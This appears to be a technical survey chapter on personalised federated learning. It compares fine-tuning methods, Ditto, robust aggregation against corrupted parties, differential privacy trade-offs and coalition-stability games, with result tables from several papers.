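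Chen and colleagues' study of personalised fine-tuning mostly uses data of this kind. They trained a global model with FedAvg for 100 rounds, and each party then fine-tuned it for 15 passes over its own data. As fine-tuning went on, accuracy on a party's own data rose or held steady while accuracy on other parties' data fell. The fall still occurred when they lowered the learning rate, changed fewer weights or added a proximal penalty. Wu and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Motley when they increased fine-tuning from one pass to 15.

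Chen and colleagues then tried training in two stages. The party first trains only the output layer, then the whole network. The table compares this with five other ways to fine-tune. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on the party's own data, then on the other parties' data.

| Data (number of parties) | Plain | Proximal penalty | Only some weights | Average of five runs | Local superior soups | Output layer first |
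|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted (50) | 54.50 / 44.16 | 61.76 / 53.58 | 61.31 / 50.21 | 56.36 / 44.94 | 56.21 / 46.81 | 63.55 / 55.35 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted (50) | 20.05 / 14.45 | 27.38 / 19.96 | 28.93 / 20.66 | 20.99 / 14.81 | 20.54 / 15.42 | 32.60 / 25.44 |
| Digits from five sources (5) | 91.17 / 67.87 | 92.09 / 81.40 | 91.43 / 76.89 | 91.82 / 70.82 | 91.59 / 73.13 | 91.20 / 82.78 |
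| Objects in six visual styles (6) | 64.90 / 42.48 | 67.20 / 56.05 | 69.62 / 50.24 | 67.48 / 44.27 | 66.37 / 45.34 | 68.50 / 57.52 |
| Chest X-rays (2) | 76.18 / 76.25 | 76.44 / 76.63 | 77.29 / 77.20 | 77.51 / 77.49 | 77.49 / 77.51 | 77.64 / 77.54 |
| Celebrity faces (4) | 90.55 / 73.76 | 93.74 / 81.11 | 91.43 / 77.32 | 89.42 / 75.28 | 89.17 / 77.35 | 93.24 / 83.32 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven labels (20) | 87.20 / 16.67 | 89.80 / 17.42 | 89.16 / 17.54 | 88.16 / 16.94 | – | 90.15 / 17.73 |

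(Local superior soups averages several models that the party has trained to average well.)

Training the output layer first gave the best accuracy on other parties' data in all seven rows, and the best on the party's own data in four. The proximal penalty was 0.3 to 5.5 points behind on other parties' data, and on the digits it preserved most of the accuracy that plain fine-tuning lost. A penalty can therefore make the decline in accuracy much smaller, though it does not stop it.

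The first two rows suggest a different problem, overfitting. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, plain fine-tuning was nine points worse than the two-stage method even on a party's own data. All the methods ran for 15 passes, so the table can't show how plain fine-tuning would have done if each party had stopped at its best point. It also leaves out the unchanged global model, so readers can compare the fine-tuning methods with each other but can't see how much any of them improved on that model.

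When labels were unevenly distributed across parties, every method scored about 90% on a party's own data and below 18% on other parties' data. Each model had in effect learned to predict its own party's labels. The order of training made almost no difference.

### Why the output layer should come first

Fine-tuning changes a network's features only for the kinds of input the party has, which can leave those features badly matched for other inputs. For example, suppose a global model scores disease risk from two signs, a and b, by computing the feature a + b and multiplying it by an output weight of 1. At one hospital the right score is 2(a + b), but none of its patients so far has had sign b.

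If the hospital fine-tunes all the weights in small steps, the output weight and the feature's weight on a rise together until each reaches about 1.41, because 1.41 · 1.41 = 2. The feature's weight on b stays at 1 because no current patient has sign b. The new score is 2a + 1.41b, which fits every current patient but will be wrong for the first patient with sign b. If the hospital trains the output weight first, that weight rises to 2 and leaves no error for the feature weights to correct. The score is then 2a + 2b, which is correct for patients with sign b only because both signs happen to need the same correction.

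Chen and colleagues measured how far the features moved during fine-tuning. On the objects in six styles, accuracy on other parties' data fell more when the features moved more, and training the output layer first reduced both the movement and the fall in accuracy. They also tested whether the two-stage method does better only because it fits the party's own data less closely. On the digits, it still did better on other parties' data when both methods were held to the same training loss.

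In another test with the digits, they swapped some of each party's labels, with different swaps at different parties, so that the parties' labels disagreed. Each cell again gives accuracy on a party's own data, then on other parties' data.

| Labels swapped | Plain fine-tuning | Output layer first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.32 / 68.76 | 91.23 / 83.08 |
| 30% | 91.12 / 55.18 | 89.20 / 72.75 |
| 40% | 90.84 / 53.70 | 90.02 / 69.89 |
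| 50% | 91.88 / 56.17 | 90.87 / 72.32 |

The two-stage method loses at most two points on a party's own data and gains 14 to 18 on other parties' data. Some of the drop from the first row to the other rows is unavoidable, because a model that has learned its own party's swapped labels should make predictions that differ from the other parties' labels.

### Cases a party has never seen

In *FedAvg for HAR*, De Luna, Peretti and colleagues (2026) tested human activity recognition (HAR) on eight activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, using motion sensors worn by 15 people. Each person was a party, and all 15 trained in each of 200 rounds. Each party's personalised model was its own copy after five passes of local training, before the server averaged the copies.

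| Model | Accuracy on everyone's data |
|---|---|
| Trained on pooled data | 0.89 |
| Global federated model | 0.81 |
| Personalised models | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| Local models | 0.30 to 0.60 |

The personalised models scored above 0.8 on their owners' data and, on average, beat the global model there. These scores may be too high because the training and test samples came from the same recordings, most of them about ten minutes long. The scores don't measure how well a model would recognise the same person on another day.

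De Luna and colleagues then removed one activity from each person's data and tested the models on the missing activities, to imitate a party that encounters something new. The local models scored zero because they had not been trained on the missing activity. The personalised models could recognise it to some extent because they started from a model that others had trained on it, but the global model did better for all 15 people. De Luna and colleagues suggest that a party could keep the global model to screen for unusual activities.

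A party that did not take part in training is in a similar position, because all of its data are new to the model. Motley's results on the four phone datasets all come from such parties. The global model recognised 84% of characters by new writers, and personalising it with half of a new writer's samples raised this to 90%. When Wu and colleagues cut the data for personalising to a half and then a quarter, the accuracy of fine-tuning fell quickly. Choosing between two cluster models was much less sensitive to the amount of data, since the party only has to compare them. A new party with very little data may therefore do better to choose among existing models than to train one.

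### What benchmarks leave out

A test on a party's own data can't reveal most of these losses, and many benchmarks offer little else. Oh and Bui (2026), in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models*, review what existing tests would miss when parties personalise large pretrained models. They list six kinds of failure:

- bias between groups of people that grows during training
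- confidence that no longer matches accuracy
- widening gaps in performance between parties
- loss of general abilities or safety behaviour through narrow training
- poor results outside a party's own kind of data
- a gradual weakening of safety behaviour over many rounds.

They then checked six federated and six centralised benchmarks for coverage of each of the six failures. None of the federated benchmarks directly measures accuracy outside a party's own kind of data, though five allow a partial estimate. None measures whether confidence matches accuracy. PFLlib, the one designed for personalised methods, covers none of the six failures. The centralised benchmarks cover more, but they need direct access to the model, and in federated learning the server may never see a party's personalised model or its outputs.

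Oh and Bui acknowledge that their ratings involve judgement. Their selection leaves out Motley, which does test personalised models on other parties' data. They argue that these failures could go unnoticed, but they don't measure how often they happen. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples weakened a language model's safety training, but that work was on centralised models.

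### Parties whose data will change

How much accuracy on other parties' data matters depends on the data a party will handle in future. A phone's keyboard will mostly process more of its owner's typing. Motley tests a similar case on Stack Overflow. Parties fine-tuned on their older posts still gained 1.3 points on average when tested on their newer ones. A hospital, however, may buy a new scanner, merge with another hospital or start to treat a different population, and its data could then look more like data from other hospitals.

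Results on a party's own data and on other parties' data can show roughly how much change a personalised model can tolerate. In *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning*, Jamoussi, Serra and colleagues (2025) tested global and personalised models on three image datasets with uneven labels, using each party's own test data and all parties' pooled test data. One set of personalised models was the parties' own copies in FedAvg, before averaging. The other came from the researchers' own method, which trains a mean and a standard deviation for each parameter and then averages the local and global values without further training. The results here weight the local and global models equally.

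Suppose a share s of a party's future cases will resemble the pooled data and the rest will resemble its own past data. The personalised model has the higher expected accuracy if

s < gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is its advantage over the global model on the party's own data and the loss is its disadvantage on pooled data. The table gives both in percentage points, with the break-even share calculated from them.

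| Data | Personalised model | Gain | Loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Party's own copy | 4.4 | 8.8 | 33% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Halfway mixture | 3.8 | 3.5 | 52% |
| SVHN house numbers | Party's own copy | 4.6 | 17.4 | 21% |
| SVHN house numbers | Halfway mixture | 4.7 | 6.7 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Party's own copy | 13.6 | 15.7 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | Halfway mixture | 11.4 | 7.3 | 61% |

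The mixture keeps most or all of the gain and cuts the loss by more than half. A party that expects its data to change therefore has good reason to stay closer to the global model than it would if it judged only by its own past data. The exact shares are only a rough guide, because a hospital's future patients may resemble neither its own past patients nor the current pool.

Ranking methods by accuracy on a party's own data can hide very poor accuracy on other data. In Jamoussi and colleagues' comparison on Fashion-MNIST, FedPop had the highest accuracy on the parties' own data, at 98.4%. On the pooled data it scored 6.5%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes.

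A personalised model may also become less accurate on unfamiliar data without becoming correspondingly less confident. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the confidence of the parties' own copies and their accuracy rose from 0.13 on their own data to 0.36 on the pooled data. For the halfway mixture, it rose from 0.08 to 0.15. A hospital can guard against this by also keeping the global model and running both on new patients. If the two models start to disagree more often, the hospital's patients may have changed, and it can notice the increase before it knows which model was right.

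## Fairness, corrupted parties, privacy and the incentive to take part

A model can be accurate on average but inaccurate for some parties, and some parties may send faulty or malicious updates. Li and colleagues designed Ditto to address both problems. They call a method fairer if accuracy varies less from party to party, and more robust if the honest parties keep a higher average accuracy when others are corrupted. They argue that with a single shared model, improving fairness tends to worsen robustness, and vice versa.

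### Why one model cannot serve outliers and ignore them

Suppose ten parties each estimate a number under squared error. Nine have data centred on 0, and the tenth reports data centred on 10. The server can't distinguish an honest party with unusual data from a corrupted one.

Suppose the best model for each of ten parties is a single number, 0 for nine of them and 10 for the tenth. Plain averaging gives a shared model of 1. A fair method that minimises the highest loss, as agnostic federated learning does, gives 5. A robust method that takes the median gives 0. The median therefore disregards the tenth party's needs even if it is honest, while the fair method lets a corrupted tenth party move the model halfway to any value it reports, so reporting 100 moves the model to 50.

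Personalised models ease this conflict. Suppose the server takes the median and each party applies Ditto's penalty with λ = 1. The nine similar parties' models stay at 0 whatever the tenth party reports, while an honest tenth party gets a model at 5, or higher if λ is smaller. A small λ also limits the damage when the server uses plain averaging. If the tenth party reports 100, the shared model moves to 10, but the other nine parties' models end up at 5 with λ = 1 and at 0.9 with λ = 0.1.

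Li and colleagues found a conflict between fairness and robustness to corrupted parties in real data. On FEMNIST, where each party holds one person's handwriting, they compared FedAvg with TERM, a fair method that gives more weight to parties with high losses. With no corrupted parties, the two were about equally accurate (0.804 for FedAvg and 0.809 for TERM). When a fifth of the parties trained on wrong labels, accuracy fell to 0.773 for FedAvg and 0.636 for TERM. Corrupted parties tend to have high losses, so TERM gave them more influence.

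Robust methods can fail even when no party is corrupted. In a version of FEMNIST where each party held only five of the 62 classes, accuracy fell from 0.720 to 0.079 when the median of the updates replaced their average. Krum, which keeps only the update most similar to the others, scored 0.457. Multi-Krum, which averages several such updates, scored 0.725.

### Ditto against its alternatives

The table gives average accuracy on honest parties' data. Ditto's results use the best single λ for each setting. Some corrupted parties send harmful updates scaled up to dominate the average.

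| Data | Corrupted parties | Global | Local | Fine-tuned | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | None | 0.804 | 0.628 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| FEMNIST | Half, wrong labels | 0.727 | 0.627 | 0.734 | 0.767 |
| FEMNIST | A fifth, scaled updates | 0.364 | 0.620 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| FEMNIST, five classes each | None | 0.720 | 0.915 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| FEMNIST, five classes each | Half, wrong labels | 0.585 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.959 |
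| CelebA faces | None | 0.911 | 0.692 | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| CelebA faces | Half, wrong labels | 0.538 | 0.682 | 0.721 | 0.721 |

Ditto beat the global model in every row but clearly beat plain fine-tuning only in the first two. It also wasn't fairer than fine-tuning on ordinary FEMNIST, where the standard deviation across parties was 0.11 for the global model, 0.10 for Ditto and 0.09 for fine-tuning.

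Under the strongest attacks, Ditto does well mainly by relying less on the shared model. When half the parties in Fashion-MNIST sent scaled harmful updates, accuracy was 0.275 for the global model, 0.876 for local models and 0.873 for Ditto. Training alone therefore worked just as well as Ditto, and it did not require choosing λ. Ditto's score was for λ = 0.1, and it fell to 0.740 with λ = 1 and 0.606 with λ = 2.

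Across all datasets and attacks, Li and colleagues report that Ditto was about six percentage points more accurate than the strongest robust alternative. On clean data, it was five points more accurate than TERM and had about 10% less variance across parties. The averages conceal several losses:

- On CelebA with half the parties using wrong labels, Per-FedAvg scored 0.756 and a method using L2GD's objective scored 0.725, against Ditto's 0.721.
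- On roadside sensor data with half the parties sending scaled updates, local models scored 0.840 and Ditto 0.827.
- On CelebA with a fifth of the parties sending scaled updates, a single shared model trained with the median scored 0.870, while Ditto scored 0.689.

In the CelebA case with scaled updates, the median kept the shared model useful, whereas Ditto's parties had only a damaged shared model and their own few photographs to rely on. Ditto can also use a robust method to train its shared model. On FEMNIST with a tenth of the parties sending scaled updates, Ditto scored 0.691, clipping (which limits the size of each update) scored 0.795, and the two together scored 0.813. With a fifth of the parties corrupted, clipping alone fell to 0.061, but the combination scored 0.672. Personalisation is therefore useful as a second defence in case the robust method fails.

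Li and colleagues also assume that parties can tell whether an attack is strong and choose a smaller λ if it is. Even with that knowledge, when a fifth of the parties on FEMNIST sent scaled updates, parties that chose their own λ scored 0.613, slightly below the 0.620 of local models.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to Ditto. *FeDABoost* (2025) tests a new fairness method based on boosting on CIFAR-10 with 196 parties. In three settings, Ditto's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.5 to 3.3 points below FedAvg's, while the new method's was 0.2 to 2.2 points above. The results table does not specify whether Ditto's scores are for its global model or its personalised ones. If they are for the global model, which trains in the same way as FedAvg's, they are not evidence against personalisation.

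### How far to trust the group when some of it is corrupted

The best λ for estimating one mean per party was σ²/(nτ²), where σ² is the noise variance and τ² the variance of the true means. Li and colleagues extend this to a case where k of the m parties are corrupted and their true means have a larger variance, τₐ². The best λ for an honest party becomes

λ = (σ²/n) · m / [mτ² + (k/(m − 1)) · (τₐ² − τ²)].

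In the earlier example, ten parties have 20 samples each, with σ² = 4 and τ² = 0.2. If two of the parties are corrupted, with τₐ² = 20, the best λ falls from 1 to 0.31. An honest party's expected error rises from 0.11 to 0.16, still lower than the 0.20 it would get alone. If it kept λ at 1, its error would be 0.21, slightly higher than if it trained alone.

Li and colleagues prove that in this setting the λ with the lowest error also gives the most even results across honest parties, so a party needn't choose between accuracy and fairness. Both the lowest error and the smallest achievable variance still increase as the attack gets stronger. The attack is also mild, because the corrupted parties' reports scatter around the same centre as everyone else's, whereas real attackers could all push in one direction.

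Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, assume that fewer than half of the parties are corrupted and that these can send anything. Each honest party minimises (1 − w) times its own loss plus w times the average loss of the honest parties. It can't compute that average exactly because it doesn't know which parties are honest, so it uses a robust substitute. The substitute's error is at most κ times the spread of the honest parties' values, where κ is roughly f/(m − 2f) for f corrupted parties out of m.

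For estimating means with many honest parties, their error bound is lowest at

w = s / [(1 + κ)s + r² + κΔ²],

where s = σ²/n is the variance of a local average, r is the party's distance from the honest parties' centre, and Δ² is the variance of the honest parties' true means. If s, r² and Δ² are all equal, the best w is 0.5 when nobody is corrupted, 0.375 when a fifth of the parties are, and 0.17 when two fifths are. Heterogeneity therefore does damage twice. It makes the honest average less relevant to each party, and it also makes corrupted updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

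For classification, leaving out constants and logarithms, Allouah and colleagues estimate the best weight as

w ≈ (√(d/n) − disc) / ((f/m) · G²), limited to between 0 and 1.

Here d is the capacity of the model class, disc is the discrepancy between the party's distribution and the honest average, and G measures how much honest gradients differ. If disc exceeds √(d/n), the party should train alone even if no party is corrupted. If disc is smaller, the presence of corrupted parties reduces the weight further.

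Their experiments generally follow this pattern. In a simulation where 150 of 600 parties were corrupted, the best w gave half the error of local estimation. They also trained classifiers for phishing websites and handwritten digits with 20 parties. When nine of the 20 were corrupted, full cooperation gave less than 50% accuracy despite a strong defence. With three or six corrupted parties and little local data, an intermediate w did best.

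The algorithm requires a lot of computation and communication, because every party runs its own training procedure and gets gradients from all the others in each step. Allouah and colleagues present it as a way to understand the problem and acknowledge that it may not be efficient enough for large models. In *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, Werner, He and colleagues (2023) instead train one model per group of similar parties. They prove that their method converges about as fast as if the groups were known in advance, even when some parties are malicious.

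Robust methods can also conflict with privacy. The server normally has to see individual updates to take a median or discard outliers, but secure aggregation hides them.

### Privacy noise affects only the shared part

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that differ only in one party's records. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

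P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, one party's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of about 2.7, apart from the small allowance δ.

Developers meet this definition by clipping each party's update and then adding noise to the total, which makes the shared model less accurate. A local model needs no noise because the party shares nothing. In the mean example with ten parties and τ² = 0.2, if the server adds noise with variance 0.18 to the shared mean, the shared mean's error rises from 0.20 to 0.38, while the local error stays at 0.20. The best λ falls from 1 to 0.5, and the best mixture's error rises only from 0.11 to 0.14. With 100 parties, the same protection would need noise with variance of only 0.0018, because each party contributes a tenth as much to the average.

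In *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022) study this for models of the form (w + θᵢ)ᵀx, where all parties share w and party i keeps θᵢ to itself. In each round, every party does the following.

1. It computes the gradient of its loss for both parts on new data.
2. It updates θᵢ on its own device, without noise.
3. It clips the gradient for w and sends it to the server.

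The server averages the clipped gradients, adds noise and updates w. The ratio a sets the step size for w relative to that for θᵢ. Setting a = 0 gives local learning, and a very large a gives global learning.

For convex losses, with m parties and n samples each, and leaving out constants, Bietti and colleagues bound the average excess risk by

βₐZ²/n + Z · √((aσ_w² + σ_θ²)/(mn)) + Z · √(a·d·G²·log(1/δ)/(m²ε²)).

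Here Z² = ‖w‖²/a + Σᵢ‖θᵢ‖² at the best solution, and βₐ is the maximum curvature times the larger of a and 1/m. The gradients for the two parts have variances σ_w² and σ_θ², d is the number of shared parameters, and G is the largest gradient a party can send. The first term reflects how far training must move from its starting point, and the second the noise in the data.

The third term is what privacy adds to the bound. It doesn't contain n, so recruiting more parties reduces it but collecting more data from each party doesn't. It disappears when a = 0, which is local learning, but then all information has to go into the θᵢ. Z² therefore grows with the number of parties, which cancels the benefit of having mn samples.

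Privacy can make local learning better even if all parties are identical. Bietti and colleagues show that, apart from the first term, the bound then favours local learning once

n ≥ m(m − 1)σ²ε² / (d·G²·log(1/δ)),

again up to a constant. With d = 100, δ = 0.0001, σ = G = 1 and ε = 1, the threshold is about 11 samples per party for 100 parties and 1,085 for 1,000 parties. Halving ε cuts each threshold to a quarter.

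For identical parties, the sum of the last two terms either always rises or always falls as a increases, so these terms favour one extreme or the other. The result therefore doesn't show that an intermediate mixture is best. The case for mixing depends on differences between parties and on experiments.

The first of Bietti and colleagues' three experiments simulated 1,000 parties whose best models agreed in 95 of 100 parameters. Global learning improved fastest at first but then stopped improving because it couldn't fit the five parameters that differed. With more noise added for privacy, purely local learning overtook mixtures of local and global learning after about 2,000 samples per party.

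In the second, the task was to predict the tags on questions for 500 Stack Overflow users, each with 300 to 500 training documents. Without noise, an intermediate mixture was the most accurate. With noise, models that relied heavily on the shared part quickly lost accuracy, and small values of a did best at reasonable levels of protection.

The third used handwritten digits from 1,000 people with about 100 training samples each. Local learning did poorly because people write digits in similar ways, so personalisation improved the balance between accuracy and privacy much less. Local learning did worst when the model was a neural network with a shared body. With a = 0 the body kept its random starting weights, and the parties could learn useful features only by giving up some privacy.

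Bietti and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each reported number of rounds. A developer would have to choose settings without knowing which would work best, so these curves show what is achievable rather than what to expect in a real deployment.

Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence-Privacy-Fairness Trade-Off in Personalized Federated Learning*, add privacy noise to Ditto. They prove, for a class of linear models, that more noise makes the parties' losses less even, and that the λ giving the most even losses falls as the noise grows. They also show that training for too many rounds can reduce accuracy, because for a fixed ε, each extra round requires more noise in all the rounds. In their image experiments, the noisy version of Ditto was 9.66% more accurate than a noisy version of pFedMe, the best of four alternatives. However, one of their settings for MNIST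 has ε = 100, which gives almost no formal protection.

Personalisation protects a party's data only if the party keeps its personalised model to itself. Bietti and colleagues' privacy guarantee holds even if all the other parties pool what they know, but not if the party publishes its own model. A hospital that released its personalised model would need separate protection for it.

### Parties that would do better alone

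Yu, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation*, counted the parties that had no reason to take part because the shared model was less accurate on their data than one they trained alone. They trained a next-word model for 80,000 Reddit users with 150 to 500 posts each, and an image classifier on CIFAR-10 divided among 100 simulated parties. They compared plain averaging, averaging with privacy noise, and the median. They then let each party adapt the shared model by fine-tuning all of it, fine-tuning only its last layer, fine-tuning with a penalty, or distillation.

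| Task | Shared model | Parties worse off than alone | Still worse off after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word | Plain averaging | 9.2% | 0.04% |
| Next word | Privacy noise | 21.2% | 1.9% |
| Next word | Median | 52.2% | 18.7% |
| Images | Plain averaging | 1% | 0% |
| Images | Privacy noise | 11% | 0% |
| Images | Median | 34% | 0% |

Protecting the shared model therefore gave many more parties a reason to leave. The median reduced average next-word accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points, yet it left most users worse off than if they had trained alone. Adaptation removed most of this harm, but 14,809 Reddit users still did better with their own models when the median was used. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that all participants benefit from adapting. Yu and colleagues suspect that the median excluded these users from the shared training so completely that the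 shared model was a bad starting point for them.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Each Reddit user's test data were the last tenth of their posts (15 to 50), so chance must have decided some of the comparisons. The results after adapting also seem to use whichever adaptation method worked best for each user, which a user couldn't know in advance.

The users who lost from plain averaging mostly wrote short, simple posts unlike other people's, such as one phrase repeated many times. Yu and colleagues retrained the model without these 7,377 users, and its average accuracy for everyone hardly changed (20.01% instead of 20.02%). Of the remaining users, only 1.3% did worse with the new model. The users with a reason to leave therefore contributed little to the others. Among hospitals, the party with a reason to leave may be the one the others need most, if the hospital with the most data gains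 least from sharing.

### When a coalition holds together

Donahue and Kleinberg analyse this problem as a game in which parties form groups, each group trains a model together, and every party wants to minimise its own expected error. An arrangement is stable if no set of parties could form a new group in which all of them would have lower expected error.

The table uses the earlier example of two small hospitals with 5 samples each and a large one with 25. It compares a single model for each group with a mixture, in which each hospital chooses the best weighted average of its group's model and its own local model. The mixture errors come from putting these numbers into Donahue and Kleinberg's formula.

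| Arrangement | Small, one model | Large, one model | Small, mixture | Large, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 |
| Two small together, large alone | 1.50 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| One small with the large | 1.72 | 0.39 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| All three together | 1.55 | 0.41 | 1.01 | 0.34 |

(In the third row, the figures for the small hospital are for the one that joins the large hospital.)

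If each group shares one model, the three hospitals won't stay together, because the large one can lower its error from 0.41 to 0.40 by leaving. Its first choice is to share with just one small hospital, but each small hospital prefers to share with the other small one, which gives it an error of 1.50 instead of 1.72. The only stable arrangement is the two small hospitals together and the large one alone.

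With mixtures, all three hospitals do best when they stay together. The small hospitals' error falls from 1.50 in the old stable arrangement to 1.01, and the large hospital's falls from 0.40 to 0.34. The large hospital gains because local weighting lets it draw a little on the group's model while keeping its own estimate. The small hospitals gain more because they keep access to the large hospital's data.

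Donahue and Kleinberg prove a general version of this. With one shared model, parties that have equal amounts of data stay in the federation only up to the sample size at which local training becomes better (10 in the example). With the best local weights, full cooperation is their only stable arrangement, however much data they have. With these weights, no party gains by leaving to work alone, even when the parties have different amounts of data.

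A set of parties may still gain by leaving together. In another of their examples, three parties have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. With mixtures, the small parties have an error of 0.280 if all four cooperate and 0.278 if they exclude the large one. The large party's data have so much weight that the shared model mostly reflects that one site. If each party can instead choose a separate weight for every other party's model, the small parties' error falls to 0.269 with all four taking part, and nobody wants to leave. But the parties must then exchange individual models, which secure aggregation would prevent.

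Stability also doesn't guarantee a good result for all parties together. Donahue (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, proves that when parties share one model per group, the worst stable arrangement has at most nine times the total error of the best arrangement. In the example with three hospitals, the stable arrangement is also the best possible with one model per group, though mixtures improve on it for every hospital.

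These games assume that parties know how much data they have but not how unusual they are, so each one decides based on its expected error. A hospital whose true average is far from the others' could discover this by testing the models on its own patients, which would give it a reason to leave that the table doesn't show. The games also leave out the burden of taking part, privacy noise and corrupted parties. Since mixing lowers the large hospital's error only from 0.40 to 0.34, even a small burden could make it leave.
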